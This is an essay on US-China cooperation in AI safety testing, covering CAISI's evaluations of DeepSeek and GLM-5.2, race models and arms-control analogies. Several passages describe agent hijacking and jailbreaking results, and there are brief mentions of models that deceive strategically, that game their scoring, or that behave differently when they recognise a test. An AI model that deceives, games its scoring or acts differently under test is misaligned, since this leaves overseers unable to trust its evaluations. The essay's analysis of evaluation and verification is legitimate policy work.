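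Published test results can tell developers much of what they would learn through direct contact. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results on hacking, safeguards or attacks against AI agents. CAISI tested all three. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks. Z.ai may have known this already, but if not, it could learn it from a public report.

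*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that outsiders can't download the leading American models, so Z.ai can't easily test them in return. And when American officials find a flaw and classify the finding, it doesn't help a Chinese developer whose model has the same flaw.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek shows how hard it is to make a comparison that both countries would accept. The center released it on September 30, 2025, following an instruction in the AI Action Plan to publish tests of Chinese frontier models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. Ticong (2025)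 reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service.

Two of the tests involved attacks. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent follow them. In jailbreaking, a user words a forbidden request to get past the model's refusals.

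| Subject | CAISI's finding | What a jointly agreed test would change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow hidden instructions | Testers in both countries would run the same attacks |
| Jailbreaking | The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, and the American models 8 percent | Testers would try each model with and without its developer's extra filters |
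| Software and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Each country would contribute tasks and seal them in advance |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less for similar results | Testers would agree on prices and repeat the test with each major release |
| Political answers | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Probably nothing, since the governments would not agree on the questions |

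Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This made it easy for critics to dismiss the evaluation. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it a political hit piece, objecting that outsiders can't reproduce private benchmarks, that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it didn't test American models for American bias. Hartford also complained that the report blurred the risk of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with that of running the downloaded model, which does not.

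Hartford, who builds models without the usual refusals, overstates some of this. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight, and keeping some tasks private is an ordinary precaution. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* stressed the absence of DeepSeek's newer V3.2, but DeepSeek had released an experimental version of it only the day before.

The complaint about open models is more serious. A criminal can download a DeepSeek model and run it without any filters, so testing the bare model is the right way to measure that danger. But comparing the result with those of American models is a poor way to judge whether DeepSeek trained its model carelessly, because American companies often add separate filters to the models they sell. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI disclosed that it had tested the American models' safeguards with these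 filters on and had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it warned that Z.ai's service might give different results.

The 12-fold figure was still cited after newer models had replaced the ones it described. The Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* repeated it in April 2026, and the CNAS report *Red Lines* applied it to "DeepSeek-based agents" in general in June. In July, CAISI reported that publicly available attacks had never hijacked GLM-5.2, although it held up less well than closed American models against attacks that an automated system kept improving. American models had also been cheaper, but in May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

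If CAISI invited a Chinese laboratory to help design a better test, the laboratory would have to consider how Americans might use the results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* cites CAISI's five reports on Chinese models to argue for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers."

### Two months behind or eight

The clearest disagreement between a developer's results and the government's was also over V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind the leading American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind according to CAISI (2026).

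Neither side seems to have misreported its scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but the two chose different sets of tests. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

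To combine such results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam design. The method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the scores. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, on a scale where 200 more points triples the odds of solving a task. But the method treats ability as a single quantity, and CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects. Different weights would give a different lag for a model that is nearly level in science but well behind in hacking.

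CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks on which its models do well, or trained them on material that resembled the public tests. CAISI's private tasks may also suit American models. If both countries contributed sealed tasks and agreed beforehand how to weight them, they could find out which of these explanations is right.

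### How Chinese laboratories and institutes test their models

Chinese developers differ a good deal in how much safety testing they publish. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compares four Chinese model families. DeepSeek eventually published a 12-page safety report on R1, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 included a section on safety evaluations. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, the paper mentions only detailed performance results. Developers seem to have become more cautious in 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* that autumn covered a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on Kimi's use for hacking, and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from gaming their scoring.

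State-backed institutes run broader tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of serious risk, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several would deceive people strategically. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Companies register for CAICT's assessments and can earn certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

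Outsiders have not always seen the most important results. An earlier version of the CAICT benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power," but the first-quarter 2025 update reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. A certificate may also show that a model passed but not by what margin.

China's main standards committee for cybersecurity has set up a group on AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting in March 2026, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognize one another's evaluation results. Such recognition would require agreed methods, which the DeepSeek comparison lacked. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so China's security agencies also help decide how to test AI.

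Concordia AI comes closest to measuring American and Chinese models on the same scale. Its monitoring platform tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. American companies might object to its choice of tests, much as Hartford objected to CAISI's.

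American developers have more money and outside expertise for testing than Chinese developers, but they have similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and "genuinely independent audits."

### Evidence about a rival's intentions

Each government also has to estimate whether the other would limit its most dangerous AI work in return for similar limits. Suppose an American official puts the chance that China would agree at 40 percent. China then does something that a willing government would do 60 percent of the time and an unwilling one 20 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, the government would be willing in 40 and would take this action in 24 of those. It would be unwilling in the other 60 and would take the action in 12. The official should now put the chance at 24 out of 36,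 or about 67 percent.

The signal hardly helps if it is easy to fake. If an unwilling government would send it 55 percent of the time, it would appear in 33 of the 60 unwilling cases, and the estimate would rise only to 42 percent.

Whether such evidence matters depends on what the official believes about the race. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), those who favor racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which going fast is best whatever the rival does, so the rival's intentions make no difference. The paper disputes this view, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If restraint is worthwhile whenever the rival will probably return it, a rise from 40 to 67 percent changes the decision, but a rise to 42 does not.

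Most public statements are easy to make insincerely. Xiao wrote in May 2026 that China had repeatedly shown it was open to dialogue on AI safety. That may be true, but a government that planned to race could say the same. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests more expensive signals, such as American funding to fix flaws in open-source software used worldwide. The fixes would also close holes that American spies might have exploited.

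The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 has also been recommended as a model for joint AI testing. American and Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion at each other's nuclear test sites. Because the visitors brought the equipment, the hosts could not easily fake the result. An AI test that scientists from both countries run together might offer some of the same assurance.

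Secrecy makes precautions harder to interpret. The NSA both defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so a Chinese official who hears about its classified test of a model's hacking ability can't tell whether the agency is checking the model's safety or looking for a weapon. Americans have the same difficulty with China. After reports in 2026 that China might restrict its open models, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether officials feared misaligned AI or the loss of Chinese know-how.

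Visits can help outsiders judge what Chinese laboratories are trying to build. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a conference in Shanghai, found that these laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work." That definition helps in judging whether they are racing toward superintelligence, and no benchmark would have revealed it. It is only moderately strong evidence, because the staff presumably knew that their visitors would report what they said.

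### What still crosses the border

Many safety findings still reach the other country. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* observes that the Chinese government also let developers release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 for anyone to download. American researchers therefore have more capable Chinese models to examine than ever.

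Scientists from the two countries also still write major reviews together. The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a guide to safety research with principles for testing and monitoring AI, included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had contributors from Berkeley and Concordia AI.

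This is strong evidence that the two research communities have not separated. But reviews summarize mostly public work, and models flow mostly one way, so the flaws that matter most are probably in closed American models that Chinese researchers can't examine properly. The flow could also shrink. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may regulate open models differently according to their risk.

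### When knowing more about a rival adds danger

Losing some information might be beneficial. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race to develop AI in which the danger can grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team settles on the safety level that serves it best given the other teams' choices.

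For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) and range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has little reason to cut precautions. A small cut changes who wins only if the race is close, but it makes disaster more likely whenever the team would have won anyway. Once both teams know where they stand, the leader cuts its precautions until the other team no longer gains by cutting its own. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap between the teams divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. The last row of the table is an exception,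 where disaster is less likely when both teams know everything than when each knows only its own capability.

The model's assumptions are severe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a static game, in which teams choose once and a disaster hurts them all equally. Real developers, by contrast, watch each other for years and can make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

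More importantly, the information in the model is only about who is ahead, and a better safety method has a different effect. Suppose both teams learn a method that gives the same safety for half the loss of speed. The team with the highest *c* − *s*/2 then wins. This is also the team with the highest 2*c* − *s*, so the method has the same effect as doubling *μ*, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher *μ* always lowers the risk. In the table, the teams move from the last row to the one above it, and the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 23 percent when both know both capabilities. This assumes that the method doesn't also make the AI more powerful, as some alignment methods do.

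The teams in the model also know exactly how safe their systems are. A real developer that has missed 40 flaws out of 100 probably thinks its system is safer than it is, and learning about those flaws might make it more careful. But that might not be enough to stop it from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a race to AGI, finds that when the winner gains a large enough advantage, competitors may race however terrible the shared disaster would be.

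Evaluation reports often combine safety findings with information about who is ahead. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 describes how well it resisted hijacking, which could help any developer build a safer agent. The report also ranks GLM-5.2's abilities against those of American models, and this kind of information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. CAISI could publish the hijacking results without the ranking, but that would hide very little because anyone can download GLM-5.2.

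## Which safety work can be shared with a rival

Most safety work falls somewhere between a defense against agent hijacking, which looks harmless to share with a rival, and a guide to getting the best hacking performance out of a model, which plainly isn't. Opponents of exchange with China argue that much safety work would help a competitor more than the researchers behind it realize.

### The case against exchange

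Safety methods can make a rival's models stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from a think tank that does much of its research for the US government, gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model toward whatever its raters prefer, which could be Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A developer can turn a hacking test into a training exercise by rewarding the model whenever it succeeds. Interpretability research has occasionally led to more efficient designs. In 2022, Stanford researchers drew on findings about how models repeat earlier patterns in a text to design H3, which handles long texts with less computation. Such efficiency matters most to developers who can't buy enough chips, as in China.

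These capability externalities matter more when only the rival gains. If American and Chinese scientists invent a method together, both countries' models improve, and the gap between them may stay the same. But if an American company explains a method it already uses, only the Chinese models improve. One-way sharing therefore tends to shrink a lead, even when the method's main purpose is safety.

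RAND also warns of a problem it calls "seatbelts and brakes." Just as a driver with good brakes may go faster, an army with more reliable AI may use it where it would otherwise have kept people in charge. If the AI is safer but still not safe enough, the total danger could rise. This objection applies even to the defense against hijacking, because an agent that resists hidden instructions is more useful to China's military as well as to its banks.

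Part of this case is out of date. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method of learning from human feedback in 2017, and Chinese companies have used it for years, so withholding it now would protect nothing. The worry still applies to unpublished methods. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of those too, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is reasonable, but withholding a safety method also leaves powerful Chinese models without it for those months, and their failures may affect other countries.

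Sharing safety tests can reveal secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to the American power grid, a tester needs to know the grid's weak points. Testers also rely on elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's best performance and can be surprisingly simple. In 2022, researchers in Tokyo and at Google found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent. They published the technique, and everyone's models benefited. A government that found a similar technique for hacking would want to keep it secret.

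A partner could also sabotage a shared tool. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "verification backdoor," a hidden flaw that would let a country appear to keep an agreement while breaking it. They suggest developing such tools openly and paying people who find flaws. Openness helps, but a backdoor can still get into an open-source tool. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression program, and then hid a backdoor in it. A Microsoft engineer found it in March 2024 while investigating why his logins were taking half a second too long.

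A government can use talks to collect intelligence or slow a competitor, and suspicions of such motives are hard to disprove. An American might suspect that China supports limits on frontier models because it is behind, much as many Chinese see American security concerns as a pretext.

### Four risks in four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues turned objections like these into a framework. They asked whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, improve a rival's capabilities more than one's own, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. They applied these questions to four kinds of work.

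Verification means checking a specific claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for running experiments. Evaluations are tests that try to discover something new about a system. Evaluation can look like verification, but checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of documents is verification, while finding out which documents it used is closer to evaluation.

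| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Checking a claim doesn't improve a model, but inspectors may see sensitive hardware and a partner may hide a backdoor |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | They mostly record what both countries already know, and nobody handles the other's systems |
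| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Shared computers have many uses, some harmful, and building on existing systems can expose them |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Testers may have to share elicitation techniques, knowledge of weapons or access to a model |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. No rating in the table is higher than moderate. The ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements. Some of the experts work at RAND, and others work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues with Chinese scientists and so has an interest in finding topics to discuss with them. The paper came out a year before Claude Mythos Preview,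 and a technique that gets more hacking ability out of a model like that might now deserve a higher rating.

The categories are also broad. Infrastructure includes Inspect, the British institute's software for running tests, which anyone can already download, so sharing it with China adds no risk. It also includes a computing cluster that both countries could use, which is much riskier. Protocols can also be risky despite their low ratings. World Trade Organization rules favor international standards over national ones, so China can use them to justify imposing standards that its own companies pushed through an international body. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of misuse an exception.

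The biggest gap in the framework is that it covers only the risks of sharing. Bucknall and colleagues explicitly leave the benefits for others to study, but work that is riskier to share may also be more useful. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that the other country doesn't know. By testing a model, the imaginary team in Beijing found 12 flaws that the Californians had missed. A common definition of "incident" would not have revealed them. If someone measured the benefits, evaluations might turn out to be more worth sharing than protocols, despite the greater risk.

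### A test of biological weapons knowledge

If an American institute has a good test of whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could share the general procedure, the questions or the scores. A Chinese institute would learn something different from each.

Testers might recruit people without laboratory training and randomly give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. Everyone plans the same laboratory task, using a harmless microbe as a stand-in, and experts grade the plans without knowing who had the model. If 12 of 60 people succeed with the model and 6 of 60 without it, the model seems to have raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/60 + 0.1 × 0.9/60), or 13 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 240 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 6 points.

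A Chinese tester could learn from this that small trials are nearly useless, but nobody could learn how to make a weapon. All four risks are minimal, and NIST's public draft guide to measuring uplift already covers this kind of study. The benefit might be considerable, because the two countries have approached the problem differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that an early CAICT test listed hazardous chemicals under "content security," alongside gambling and pornography. That kind of test checks whether a model says something forbidden, while the Biden administration's order focused on whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. The paper draws on documents collected in April 2024, and Chinese institutes have since added tests of more serious risks, so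 the difference has probably narrowed.

The questions are much more dangerous to share. A hard question with its correct answer is a small piece of an instruction manual, and several hundred of them would show which steps experts consider difficult. They might also reveal what American biodefense laboratories know. A Chinese developer with the questions could train a model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. Someone could also steal the questions from the developer, which should worry both governments.

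The United States and China could avoid exchanging test questions by each writing their own to the same specification. Both would then run their tests on a few models that anyone can download. If the American questions turned out to be harder, testers could use these models' scores to estimate the difference and adjust for it. The method would work less well if the two sets of questions covered different skills, since a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

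The risk of sharing a model's test scores depends on the model and how detailed the scores are. An overall score for a downloadable model reveals little that a rival couldn't learn by running the model. Detailed scores for an unreleased American model tested with its safeguards off would show a spy whether the model was worth stealing and what to use it for. Reporting only whether the model stayed below an agreed limit would reveal less, but the Chinese government would have to trust the report.

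A secure enclave might reduce that problem. It is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner see inside. The developer would load the model, the foreign tester would load the questions, and only the agreed result would come out. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that protect the test questions. But American companies design most of the suitable chips, and the Chinese government, which summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws, would probably not trust those chips with its secrets.

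### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. The United States began installing them in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons in allied countries and worried that a rogue officer or a foreign government might use one. It also shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do this because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an unauthorized launch and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

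The arrangement required very little trust. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and locked Soviet weapons made the United States safer even if it got nothing in return. Soviet engineers could build their own locks from the idea and check that they worked, so they didn't have to worry about an American backdoor.

Even so, sharing didn't become routine. RAND notes that American experts had prior contact with their Soviet counterparts, and that a lack of such contact hindered later cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which is the source of the worry about seatbelts and brakes. Locks also work only if their owners use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years, although the Air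 Force denied it.

The analogy with AI fails in several ways. The idea of a lock is separate from the weapon, while many alignment methods change the model and can improve it. The Soviets also had to turn a rough design into reliable hardware, but a few pages of computer code may be a complete safety method, ready to copy. Later PALs could disable a weapon after too many wrong codes, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Sharing a better way to teach refusals would do little to prevent this.

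Standards for protecting a model's weights are probably the nearest equivalent in AI. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop these together while keeping their own security arrangements secret, as they have with encryption standards. The United States would benefit if criminals couldn't steal a powerful Chinese model. But the same protection would make the model harder for American spies to steal, and Soviet locks had no comparable drawback for the United States. The NSA might reasonably be ambivalent, since it both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones.

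### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was a response to a long argument over how to measure underground nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting such tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate held off approving it, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions from abroad.

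American analysts estimated the size of an explosion from the earth tremors it caused, using the formula M = A + B log *q*, where M is the strength of the tremor, *q* is the size of the explosion in kilotons, and A and B are numbers worked out from earlier tests, mostly in Nevada. But the hot rock under Nevada absorbs much more of a tremor than the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore looked bigger in Kazakhstan, and analysts had to subtract a correction. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

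In 1977, Air Force advisers recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure of not missing a violation. As a result, some legal Soviet tests appeared to break the limit, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. An explosion of known size in Kazakhstan would have largely settled the matter.

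The Reagan administration preferred a different method, CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. The faster the cable shortened, the bigger the explosion. But misjudging the distance by one meter could change the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

At their summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to test their methods for measuring nuclear explosions on each other's bombs. A Reagan Library statement (1988) describes the plan for one explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and another near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan that September, with scientists from both countries measuring each one and discussing the results. The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. Their cable reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while according to the Soviet news agency TASS,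 the Soviet seismic stations that American experts had dismissed as unreliable measured 140.

The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. The online history *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the project with making the approval possible and with starting the cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists had mattered more than the measurements.

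Van der Vink and Paine are more critical. They argue that seismic methods were already good enough, and that American officials promoted CORRTEX because it couldn't detect secret tests and so couldn't help police a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government valued CORRTEX for that reason, because time spent on it held off pressure for a ban. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group that wanted a ban, so they weren't neutral, but the official's admission is strong evidence. Technical talks between rivals can make progress and still serve as a delaying tactic. The US government also refused to publish the results from Kazakhstan, although the Soviet Union had agreed to their release, so outside scientists couldn't use them to improve their methods.

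AI testers could copy the most useful part of the experiment, which was measuring the same thing with both countries' methods. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory each tested the same downloadable model and compared their methods and results, they might find out why their scores differ, much as an explosion of known size would have exposed the error in the Nevada formula. Neither would have to reveal anything about an unreleased model.

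Doing this with secret models would be harder than it was with nuclear tests. An explosion has a single size, but a model's score depends on the tools and time it gets, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The cable also measured the blast without revealing much about the bomb's design, but testers who can question a frontier model freely may learn enough from its answers to help train a copy. A company may also update its model the following week, making the result obsolete.

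The host could also present a weaker model than the one it uses. Publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file containing the model's weights, would partly solve this. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the weights. A visiting tester could then confirm that the model on the test computer matched the one the host had declared. This wouldn't rule out an undeclared model in another building, and there is no way to detect one as reliably as seismic stations can detect a large undeclared explosion from thousands of miles away.

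### What the two governments might discuss

One way to choose topics for talks is to look for concerns that both countries already share. Siddiqui and colleagues did this by comparing 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They found strong agreement on making AI systems reliable, telling users how the systems work, and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities and testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

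They recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would work on the reliability of ordinary commercial products, and companies would cooperate on labeling AI-generated images and text. Unofficial dialogues would explore newer ideas, such as registering the most powerful models.

In their proposal for governments, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues mainly want officials to agree on which dangers to test for and what result should cause alarm. That is closer to a protocol than to an evaluation, and it resembles sharing the general procedure for the biology test without sharing the questions. The proposal may therefore conflict less than it seems to with the framework of Bucknall and colleagues, which rates evaluations as one of the riskier areas. Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers.

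Their study is clearly weaker in 2026 because executive branch documents supplied 161 of its 189 American passages, and many came from the Biden order that Trump revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that talks would not necessarily be most valuable on subjects where the two countries agree. Two governments that agree about reliability may have little to teach each other about it, and might learn more from a subject on which they differ, such as how to test for chemical weapons.

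RAND would keep technical research out of the talks and have the two governments discuss risk management, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since as of January 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some kind of it and American officials were still debating how to do it. This proposal is the most cautious and the easiest to defend to Congress, but it would exclude the joint work on verification that Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe. That would be a loss if the governments ever wanted an agreement they could check, because each is more likely to trust a tool it helped build.

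The proposals overlap most on incidents, the subject the governments chose for their new channel in September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust. Participants from both countries in the long-running dialogue that Brookings helps organize have also expressed concern about hacking and biological risks.

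Some former American officials defend the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's AI development. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint." She said talks show the United States where China is heading with AI and what has worked or failed there, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Without them, she added, it would be harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it."

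Chu's remark is a good answer to Americans who think only China gains from talking. It is also what a suspicious Chinese official would expect an American to say, and Chu made it at a public event that a Hong Kong newspaper covered. If Chinese delegates believe the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will presumably say less about their own failures, which safety researchers most need to hear about.

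Rivals have sometimes dealt with this by agreeing on how much each may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, the United States, Russia and more than 30 other countries let one another fly unarmed planes over their territory to take photographs. The treaty limited how much detail the cameras could capture, and the observed country could inspect the plane first or supply its own. An AI equivalent might let visitors ask a model a fixed number of questions on agreed subjects. This would be a cruder control than limiting a camera's resolution, because one well-chosen question can reveal a great deal. The treaty is still in force, but the United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over some areas, and Russia left a year later.
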